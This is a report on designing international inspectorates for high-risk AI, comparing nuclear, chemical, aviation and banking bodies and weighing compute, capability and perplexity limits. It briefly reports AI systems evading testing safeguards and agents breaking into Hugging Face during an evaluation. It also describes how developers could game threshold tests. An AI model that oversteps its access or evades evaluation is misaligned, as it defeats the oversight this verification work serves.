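# Designing international inspectorates with authority over high-risk AI systems

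## What an international inspectorate is, and why one is proposed for AI

An international inspectorate is a standing body whose staff check on site whether governments or companies follow an agreed rule, and report what they find. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, whose inspectors visit nuclear plants to check that nobody has diverted uranium or plutonium to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague does similar work at chemical plants and at the sites where states stored and destroyed their arsenals. Civil aviation, banking and sport also have inspectorates, with quite different powers. In September 2026 a group of national leaders asked the members of the United Nations to consider a new institution for the most capable AI systems, whose tasks would include verification.

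States can also inspect one another without an international inspectorate. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left. They and their successors did this for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) examines a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. In treaties among many states, an institution supplied the inspectors in 47.4% of cases, roughly ten times the rate for two-party treaties.

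One reason to use an international inspectorate is that having states inspect each other would be hard to manage. If each of the OPCW's 193 member states inspected all the others, there would be 193 × 192 = 37,056 inspecting relationships. Andersson Sundén and colleagues give a second reason, arguing that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politically motivated. Neither argument depends on their count of multilateral mechanisms, which is weaker support for an AI inspectorate than it may look. The count records what negotiators chose, not how well the choice worked, and more than half of the mechanisms had no institutional inspectors.

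### Standard-setters, panels, regulators and auditors

A standard-setter writes the rule and leaves the checking to others. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, publishes standards for factories and offices but does not certify them. The closest equivalent in AI is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) describes a role for it in making test methods and results easier to compare across countries.

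Scientific panels summarise what researchers already know. The UN has had one for AI since 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from all five UN regions and is led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the panel argued in its first report that policymakers need scientific evidence, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. The panel faces this problem itself, because its members can read what developers publish but have no right to inspect data centres.

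National regulators do have such rights, often with the power to fine or close a company, but only in their own countries. Other governments also give little weight to a regulator's findings about its own country's national champion. If an American agency reports that an American model is safe, officials in Beijing can't tell whether that is true or just what the American government wants them to believe. American officials would have the same problem with a Chinese agency's report on a Chinese model.

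A hired auditor may see more of a company than any government inspector does, but the company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and usually has a say in what the auditor may publish. In the Paris text, developers promise to support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them considerable room to decide that it is not appropriate. An inspectorate's right to inspect comes instead from an agreement among governments, so the inspected party cannot cancel it by switching auditors.

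Real organisations mix these roles. The International Civil Aviation Organization writes the rules for flying and audits how well governments apply them. IAEA inspectors rely heavily on the records that national nuclear authorities keep.

### How states put an inspectorate together

Most inspectorates start with a treaty in which states promise to do something or to refrain from it, and consent to checks. The mandate is the legal statement of whom the inspectors may check, what they may check, and against which rule. Treaties bind states, not companies, so each government then has to pass laws that require its own firms to keep records and admit inspectors. Negotiators can set up a new organisation to do the checking, as they did for chemical weapons, or assign the work to an existing one. For example, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave the task of checking states without nuclear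 weapons to the IAEA, which had existed since 1957.

The inspected party next submits a declaration, which is a report on its own sites, materials or activities. For example, a chemical company tells its ministry how much of a listed substance it made last year, and the ministry passes the figure to the inspectorate in The Hague. Inspectors then check whether the declaration is correct, meaning that what it states is true, and complete, meaning that it covers everything it should. A visit can settle correctness fairly quickly, but completeness is much harder to establish because inspectors have to look for what was left out without being told where it is.

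The inspectors belong to the secretariat, the permanent staff who work under a director general and answer to the organisation, not to their home governments. These staffs are small for their workload. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the OPCW has about 100 inspectors, and the IAEA carries out some 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities. A governing board of member states directs the inspectorate and votes on its findings. The IAEA's board has 35 members and the OPCW's has 41. Inspectors establish what happened at a site, and the board's diplomats, acting on instructions from their governments, decide whether it amounts to a violation.

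Several of the bodies below depart from this pattern. The UN Security Council imposed UNSCOM on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The Financial Action Task Force is not based on a treaty, and member governments supply many of its assessors. The World Anti-Doping Agency is a foundation under Swiss private law. The test-ban organisation runs 337 monitoring facilities worldwide but cannot send inspectors anywhere until its treaty enters into force.

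| Body | Founded | Subject | Whom it inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 1957 | Nuclear material | States, at their nuclear sites |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | 1997 | Chemical weapons | States and their chemical industry |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) | 1996 | Nuclear test explosions | States, once the treaty is in force |
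| UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) and its successor UNMOVIC | 1991, 1999 | Weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles | Iraq |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | 1947 | Civil aviation | National aviation authorities |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | 1989 | Money laundering and terrorist financing | Governments |
| World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) | 1999 | Doping in sport | Anti-doping agencies, sports federations and laboratories |
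| Euratom | 1958 | Civil nuclear material in the European Union | Operators of nuclear installations |
| European Central Bank (ECB), as bank supervisor | 2014 | Banking | Large banks in the euro area |

### How a developer makes a frontier AI system

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability, together with the software that runs it. Its developer is the company or public body that trains it. Training requires computing power, or compute, which comes from specialised chips that carry out huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Developers install tens of thousands or more of these chips in data centres, which are large halls with heavy cooling and a power supply big enough for a town.

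The developer carries out the training run there. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start out random. The training software feeds the model text, compares the model's guess at each next word fragment with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the guess would have been better. It does this over trillions of fragments. Later, the developer sets the model tasks, such as programming problems, scores its attempts, and adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. Much of a model's skill at long practical tasks comes from this later stage.

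Engineers count the work in single steps of arithmetic, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb for the text-reading stage is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where C is the total number of operations, N the number of weights and D the number of text fragments. Take an invented model with a trillion weights (10¹²) and 20 trillion fragments (2 × 10¹³). Training it takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. One chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need some 9,500 years for that; 30,000 of them need about 116 days. The finished weights, at two bytes apiece, come to two terabytes, which fit on a portable drive. Whoever copies that drive has the model.

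This imbalance matters a great deal to an inspector because a hall with 30,000 chips is much harder to hide than a drive. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI Models*, a brief for the Secretary-General, counts verification through computing power among the most promising approaches, along with audits by people and safeguards in software and hardware.

The developer tests the model during and after training. A capability evaluation is a test of what the model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a bank's software. The result depends partly on the testers' skill and on the tools and time they give the model, so failing the test is only moderate evidence that the model lacks the ability. The comparison with chemical weapons is weaker here. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian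 use. The same cluster of chips, however, can train both medical models and cyberweapons. An inspector at a chemical plant can check whether a substance is present, but an inspector at an AI developer has to judge whether a capability is dangerous, and experts may disagree about that even with the same test results.

The company's own staff then start using the model, commonly well before any customer does. They use it to write code and run experiments, often through agents, which are programs that let the model take many steps on a computer without a person approving each one. A model can cause harm before it is released. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during an evaluation.

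Most leading developers keep a model's weights on their own machines and let customers send in requests, so they can still monitor how people use the model, change it or withdraw it. Others publish the weights. Anyone can then download them and remove the safeguards, a risk the signatories in Paris acknowledged, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

The leading AI developers are all in the United States or China. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American, and their closest competitors, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are Chinese. Other countries have capable companies, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, but these are not among the leaders. The OPCW's inspectors visit chemical plants in dozens of countries, but an AI inspectorate would start with perhaps a dozen companies to inspect, and the American and Chinese governments could together shut it out of nearly all of them.

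### The call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, two days before a UN Security Council meeting about AI, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal titled *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They also wrote that leading scientists and executives were warning that development could outpace the ability to manage its risks.

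They asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified outsiders who have "sufficient access to assess risks". They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They asked UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

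That last request is worded more softly than much of the coverage. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the new body would "verify compliance". In *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026) carried a summary for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK in which the body would summon states that overstep the limits. A body that verifies compliance employs inspectors and issues findings, whereas one that enables verification might only supply methods and equipment and leave the checking to governments. The leaders may have wanted an inspectorate, but the text they signed commits them only to exploring something that could turn out to be one. They also left open who would make the testing mandatory. Because they asked for tests before deployment, a company could meet the request as worded even if its own staff had already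 been running the model for months.

Leaders and ministers of 20 countries endorsed the statement at the launch, as did Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The statement stayed open for others to endorse, and on 22 September both Stanciuc and The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) put the number of countries at 21.

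The United States and China, which have the leading developers under their jurisdiction, had not signed the call, and neither had the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India. Their reasons differed. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that the American government sees no need for global controls, that the Chinese government does not oppose oversight within the UN, and that the British prime minister wanted to broker an agreement himself. When an NRK interviewer asked the Norwegian minister for digitalisation, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal changes, he more or less conceded that it changes little, but said there was no other way when frontier research is concentrated in a few companies in a few countries.

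France, Japan and the United Kingdom, which had not joined the September call, were among the nine governments that signed the Paris Declaration seven weeks later, on 9 November. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States and China again stayed out. The declaration cites the September call and goes further in places. For instance, developers undertake to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. But it is the weaker document, because it places safety standards under the oversight of "competent national authorities" and mentions no new international institution. On incident reports, the signatories agreed to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help". *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the French safety group CeSIA's complaint that the declaration lacks teeth.

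Suppose inspectors reported that a developer in one of two countries that distrust each other had kept to an agreed limit. Officials in the other country would want to know who had picked and paid the inspectors, which buildings they had not entered, and whether the model they tested was the one the company really used. The inspected government would want to know what else the inspectors had learned and whom they might tell. The UN Scientific Advisory Board asks for "trusted, visible, and confidential ways to verify claims" about frontier AI, but visibility and confidentiality conflict, because a doubter wants to see the evidence that a developer most wants to keep secret. Every choice in the design of an AI inspectorate therefore raises the question of how to make its findings believable to states that distrust each other and cannot see all the evidence.

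## Mandate: what inspectors check and against which rule

Mandates differ most in what inspectors must establish. IAEA inspectors count nuclear material, and OPCW inspectors mostly confirm that banned chemicals are absent. Other inspectors have had to judge what a machine can do or whether an organisation manages its risks properly. Most proposals for AI would require inspectors to judge a capability or a safety process, and a hostile government can dispute such judgements more easily than a count.

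### Counting nuclear material

States without nuclear weapons agree with the IAEA to keep all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The inspectors' task is to notice in time if a state diverts a significant quantity, roughly the amount that could yield one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20% of that isotope). Its timeliness goal for detection is one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that have not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. These periods reflect how long engineers would need to turn each material into bomb parts.

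The basic method is bookkeeping:

$$\text{MUF} = B + R - S - E,$$

where B is the stock at the start of the period, R what the plant received, S what it shipped, and E the stock measured at the end. MUF stands for material unaccounted for. Take an invented plant that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 780 kg and ends with 117 kg. Three kilograms are missing, but probably nobody stole them, because every measurement has some error. Suppose the error on the whole balance is 8 kg, or 1% of what came in. An inspector who wants a 95% chance of noticing a diversion, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, can then rely on the balance only for losses above about 26 kg, which is more than three significant quantities. This is one reason the IAEA also uses cameras and seals at such plants.

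The IAEA's 8 kg figure for plutonium is a convention. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg, and critics have long wanted a lower figure. But because the figure is fixed, inspectors don't have to argue about bomb design whenever plutonium goes missing.

Inspectors can confirm by counting that a state holds the 117 kg of nuclear material it declared, but not that it declared everything, since another 10 kg might be in a building it left out. After Iraq's hidden programme was discovered in 1991, the IAEA's governing board confirmed that inspectors should check for completeness as well as correctness. The agency now concludes at most that declared material stayed in peaceful use when inspectors have only standard access, but it can conclude this for all of a state's nuclear material if the state has granted wider access. An AI mandate would also need to distinguish correct declarations from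 complete ones, since a developer could report six training runs accurately and omit a seventh.

### Confirming that a banned chemical is absent

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical made or kept for use as a weapon. Inspectors can't check intentions at thousands of factories, so negotiators added three lists of chemicals, called schedules, to guide where inspectors look and what they look for.

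- Schedule 1 contains warfare agents such as sarin and VX, along with some of their ingredients. These have almost no peaceful use, and a state may hold at most one tonne in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment.
- Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some commercial use, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and certain inks. For most of them, a plant must declare its activity above one tonne a year and becomes liable to routine inspection above ten.
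- Schedule 3 contains bulk industrial chemicals such as phosgene, with thresholds of 30 tonnes for declaration and 200 tonnes for inspection.

At a Schedule 2 plant under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors check that production matches the declaration and that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical. The tonnage a plant handles determines whether they visit it. Their finding is a yes or no about a named substance, which is easier to defend than an opinion about the owner's intentions. However, it covers only the places and samples they examined.

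### Judging a missile's range and an aviation authority's work

Inspectors have judged capabilities before. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council banned Iraq from having ballistic missiles with a range above 150 km. In December 2002 Iraq declared a missile, the Al Samoud 2, that had flown as far as 183 km in tests. Although the limit was a specific distance, the two sides disagreed about test conditions, and Iraqi officials argued that a fully loaded missile would stay within the limit. The UN inspectorate, UNMOVIC, asked outside experts to calculate the range from Iraq's data, and in February 2003 they concluded that both versions of the missile could exceed 150 km. Iraq began destroying the missiles the following month.

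Civil aviation offers a precedent for judging a safety process. ICAO's auditors ask several hundred standard questions about how a national authority licenses pilots, inspects airlines and follows up on defects, and they publish the percentage of satisfactory answers. A country can score well and still have a crash, because the auditors check how the authority works, not whether each aircraft is safe.

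### Three candidate units for AI

AI has no physical measure of danger comparable to a quantity of plutonium, so legislators have mostly used training compute to decide which models to regulate. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must then assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶ operations and places the heaviest duties on developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A 2023 American executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also used 10²⁶ but set a threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

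A developer can estimate compute from the size of the model and its training data, or from the hardware:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{share of peak achieved} \times \text{time}.$$

For the invented trillion-weight model described earlier, either method gives about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. An inspector could check the hardware figures against chip logs and electricity bills. Regulators currently rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical means of checking them (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

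*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes bookkeeping that resembles the plutonium balance. A data centre records what its chips did, inspectors re-run a sample of the recorded jobs, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart would prefer an agreement under which developers need international approval of a safety case, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe. They use a compute limit as their example because they think the field understands AI safety too poorly to specify such an agreement.

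Measured capability is a closer guide to danger than training compute, but neither the EU nor California sets a numerical limit on it. The European Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ operations if it judges the model's capabilities or reach to be comparable to those of models above that threshold. Researchers have general scales for capability. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one score. The evaluation organisation METR uses a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that pace the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, so a limit in hours would need frequent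 revision.

General scales also measure danger only indirectly. Developers' own safety policies use more direct criteria. As of April 2025, for instance, OpenAI's policy placed a model in its "High" category for biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Testing for this requires deep access to the model and trials with people, or realistic substitutes for them.

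The other candidate is a developer's published safety framework, which sets out how the developer will test its models and what it will do about the results. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow one. An inspector compares the framework with the company's records to see whether staff ran the promised tests, the named executive signed off, and the safeguards went live before the model did. Most of these questions have factual answers. The weakness is that the developer writes the rule, so it can promise little. It can also change the text, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An international inspectorate would therefore need a minimum standard for the frameworks.

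### Four hard cases

A model can be dangerous and still fall below the compute threshold. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, reports a disclosure that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made in December 2026. He said that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. If California's regulators count the same operations as McCandlish did, some of the world's most capable models fall outside the state's definition of a frontier model. The EU's lower threshold would cover more of them, but better software keeps reducing the compute that a given capability requires. A capability test would identify such a model if somebody ran it. A framework would help only if the developer was required to have one and had applied it to models of that size.

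Inspectors may also face a model that only the company's own staff use. The same article describes three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, the last of which scored well above the company's best public model. A compute threshold works for such models because the developer performs the computing operations whether or not it releases the model. The event that triggers a legal duty matters more than the threshold's unit. The EU's duties mostly attach to models placed on the market, and a recital exempts some purely internal uses. SB 53 requires large developers to cover internal use in their frameworks and send summaries of their risk assessments to the state. A capability mandate would have to require tests before staff start using a model.

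Compute rules are less likely to catch distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Suppose a large model with a trillion weights writes 2 trillion fragments of text, and a developer trains a model with 30 billion weights on them. By the rule of thumb *C* ≈ 6*ND*, training the small model takes 3.6 × 10²³ operations. Writing the text takes about 2 operations per weight per fragment, or 4 × 10²⁴ in total. Even if regulators count both, as the AI Act's recitals suggest they should, the sum of about 4.4 × 10²⁴ is less than half the EU threshold. New York's legislators tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act that they passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. Capability tests work better because the result doesn't depend on how the developer made the model. But the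 developer may be a company that inspectors don't know about and that has published no framework.

The last case is a model that someone alters after the test. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, can remove a model's safeguards. For the trillion-weight model, fine-tuning on 10 million fragments takes 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, one two-millionth of the 1.2 × 10²⁶ in the original run. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if it uses more than about a third of the original compute, so this change would fall far below the threshold. But a capability result applies only to the version that inspectors tested. Scher and Thiergart want proof that the code and weights in the evaluation match those in use, which a digital fingerprint could help supply, but even a harmless update changes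 the fingerprint. A safety framework is the most useful instrument here, because it can specify which changes call for new tests, and inspectors can check from dated records whether the company ran them.

### The proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different unit. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's summary in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer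 that broke it. They suggested perplexity as the measure, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. At each point in the text the model assigns a probability *p* to the fragment that actually comes next. Over *N* fragments,

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i,$$

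and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Suppose a model gives the next four fragments probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 + 1.39) / 4 = 1.04 and its perplexity 2.8, so it is about as unsure as someone choosing among 2.8 equally likely options. A better model that gives each fragment a probability of 1/2 has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

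Pachocki reported a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training, and that the score has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025.

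This unit is useful to inspectors because anyone with the model and the sample text can repeat the calculation, even before the company's staff start using the model. Unlike compute, the score also reflects improvements in software.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw three drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit. The first is that it covers only pretraining, when the model learns from text, and misses the later stage, when the model learns from scored tasks. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives his figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss (another name for log-perplexity) but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability scale. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149,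 so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Others found the same gap. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's score hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated the size of the effect from 19 models with published weights. At constant perplexity, their scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. If the same held for the leading developers, which Ivanov is not sure of, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. That would still be a substantial slowdown, so the gap is a reason to add other measures, but not necessarily to drop this one.

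Kaplan's second objection, that developers could cheat, is more damaging for a body that has to enforce the limit. At almost no cost, they could train a model so that its loss looks worse but its abilities stay the same. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a developer stops its model from ever writing a Z. The model then gives every Z in the sample text a probability of zero, which makes its perplexity infinite, yet it may be as able as before. Thirdly, Kaplan expects that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more training on scored tasks, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against their developers' intentions.

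The unit, perplexity per token, is also a problem. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more fragments per word than OpenAI's. If a model gives a whole word a probability of 1/4, its perplexity on that word is 4. If it splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of 1/2, the word is as likely as before, but the perplexity is 2. Counting per character and using the same sample text for everyone would fix this fairly easily. Cheating is harder to address, because inspectors would have to show that a developer had made its model's score worse on purpose.

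### Findings of fact and findings of opinion

Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what governments worry about, but harder to establish. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, based on ratings from its own models. METR examined the same question with extensive access to the company, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides remained quite uncertain. That uncertainty is tolerable when a cooperative company has invited the evaluator, but in inspections between the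 United States and China it would give either government an excuse to reject any finding it disliked.

A mandate can avoid much of this by settling the arguable points in advance. If the rule is that a model must not give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, two competent inspectors could run the same tests and disagree about "meaningful". Suppose instead that a model, with specified tools and five attempts per task, must not solve more than 40 of 200 tasks in a sealed set, and it solves 44, or 22%. The standard error is √(0.22 × 0.78 / 200), about 3 percentage points, so the model's true success rate on such tasks might well be under 20%. The developer could reasonably dispute a violation if the limit applies to the true rate, but not if it applies to the score. The IAEA's 8 kg figure works like a limit on the score, because governments accepted it beforehand and inspectors only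 have to compare their measurements with it.

For AI, the mandate would have to identify the model by its weights and surrounding software, and set a deadline for the test. It would also have to specify the unit, the method, the tools and number of attempts, and how to treat measurement error. Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a useful check on such definitions in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* Reasonable experts should largely agree on how to classify an activity, even when they disagree about how much it contributes to capabilities.

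Precise rules are easier to game, however. A developer could train a model to solve 39 of the 200 tasks, or stop just short of a compute threshold. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this by supplementing its schedules with a general ban, so a poison is illegal as a weapon even if no schedule lists it. An AI mandate could similarly combine a low compute threshold, to determine which developers have to submit declarations, with fixed capability tests, to determine which models need further safeguards. Inspectors could also test a model that fell below both thresholds if they had reason to think it dangerous. Their conclusion would then partly be expert opinion, and their report should label it as such.

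Negotiators should keep numerical thresholds out of the treaty's main text, because any they choose will soon be out of date. The standard safeguards agreement refers only to "significant quantities", and the IAEA can change the number of kilograms without a new round of ratification. In the EU, the Commission can amend the 10²⁵ threshold under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. The chemical schedules are in an annex with a simplified amendment procedure, but even that is slow. New entries covering Novichok nerve agents took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack of March 2018. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about 180-fold in 27 months. An AI inspectorate would probably need a technical committee that can replace test sets and adjust thresholds within weeks, with a short period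 in which the governing board can overrule it. The treaty itself would fix which risks the committee may address, so that governments know what they are agreeing to.

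## Whom to inspect: governments, regulators or companies

IAEA and OPCW inspectors enter nuclear and chemical plants, but they hold the state responsible for what they find there, even when a private company owns the plant. ICAO and FATF instead audit the government agencies that supervise airlines and banks. In the European Union, some bodies have direct power over companies: Euratom over nuclear operators, the European Central Bank over large banks and, since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office over developers of general-purpose models. For AI, the choice matters mainly because it affects how much secret information inspectors need to see. Someone who audits a regulator can do much of the work without seeing a model's weights, but has to trust that the regulator examined the model properly.

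### ICAO's audits of aviation authorities

ICAO has run compulsory audits of its member states since 1999. They go roughly as follows:

1. The government signs a standard agreement to accept audits. It describes its aviation sector in a questionnaire and rates itself on ICAO's standard questions, attaching evidence.
2. ICAO decides which countries to visit, and how thoroughly, from these answers, earlier results and the amount of air traffic.
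3. A small team spends a week or two at the national authority. The auditors read the rules, check the training of the authority's inspectors, and pull files to see how staff licensed a pilot or approved an airline. They may also visit an airline or airport to see whether the authority's supervision reaches it.
4. The auditors mark each question satisfactory or unsatisfactory.
5. The government comments on the draft report and submits a plan for fixing the problems, which ICAO then follows up.

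The questions fall under eight headings. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) classes five as regulation, such as aviation law, and three as implementation, such as licensing and resolving safety problems. The overall percentage of satisfactory answers can hide a gap between the two groups.

A hypothetical country might have 500 applicable questions on regulation and 200 on implementation. If it gets 450 of the regulation questions and 90 of the implementation questions right, it scores 540 out of 700, or 77%. That score looks respectable even though the country's authority does less than half of the practical work properly. ICAO also publishes results by heading, so other governments can see the gap if they check those results.

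When auditors find that a country's aviation authority has let an airline fly without establishing that it meets minimum standards, ICAO can record a "significant safety concern" and alert other governments. ICAO can't ground the airline, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can bar a country's airlines if the country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, and China recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet those standards, as Trager and colleagues point out.

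### FATF's separate scores for law and results

FATF's assessors score a country twice. They first compare its laws with FATF's 40 recommendations and rate each one compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. Most of this is desk work. They then spend about two weeks in the country interviewing police, prosecutors, supervisors and bankers, and rate its effectiveness on 11 outcomes as high, substantial, moderate or low. One outcome is that the authorities investigate and prosecute money laundering. The government has to show this with cases and figures, and a new law isn't enough. Member governments discuss the draft and settle the ratings before publication, which gives allies of the assessed country a chance to argue for a higher rating.

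The two scores can differ a lot. FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% in 2012, but that results lagged well behind.

An AI version could ask for similar evidence, such as whether the regulator has tested a model with its own staff, whether it learned of any incident before the company reported it, and whether any company has delayed a release because of the regulator's findings. The answers would expose a law that nobody enforces. However, money laundering happens every day and leaves cases to count, while governments want AI regulation partly to prevent disasters that may never have happened before. The absence of disasters therefore wouldn't show whether a regulator was effective or just lucky.

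### Direct power over nuclear operators and banks

Nuclear operators in the EU send accounts of their nuclear material directly to the European Commission, whose Euratom inspectors check them. Under the Euratom Treaty, the inspectors have access at all times to all places, data and people dealing with the material they safeguard. If someone refuses them access, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. The Commission can also punish companies. In 1990 it put a fuel maker in Lingen, Germany, under outside administration for four months after some of its uranium had gone to the United States unrecorded, and the court later upheld the decision. The treaty exempts material that a state is using for defence.

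The European Central Bank directly supervises about 110 large banks. Its inspection teams, which include staff of national supervisors, can arrive unannounced, copy records and question employees. In countries that require a judge's permission for these inspections, the judge may check that the order is genuine and not arbitrary or excessive, but may not decide whether the inspection is necessary. The bank can impose fines of up to 10% of annual turnover and withdraw a banking licence.

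Some of these inspections resemble what an AI inspectorate would do with a developer's safety framework. Large banks use their own statistical models to estimate how risky their loans are, and they can hold less capital against loans the models rate as safer. Between 2016 and 2021 the European Central Bank carried out about 200 on-site investigations of such models at 65 banks. Inspectors with access to the banks' data and staff could show that the banks' estimates had been too favourable. As a result, the banks' risk-weighted assets, the total on which capital requirements depend, rose by about €275 billion, or 12%.

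The EU's inspection powers would be hard to copy in a global inspectorate. EU law binds companies directly, and member states accept a common court that can settle a dispute over entry within days, but the United States and China share no such court.

### What the AI Office can demand

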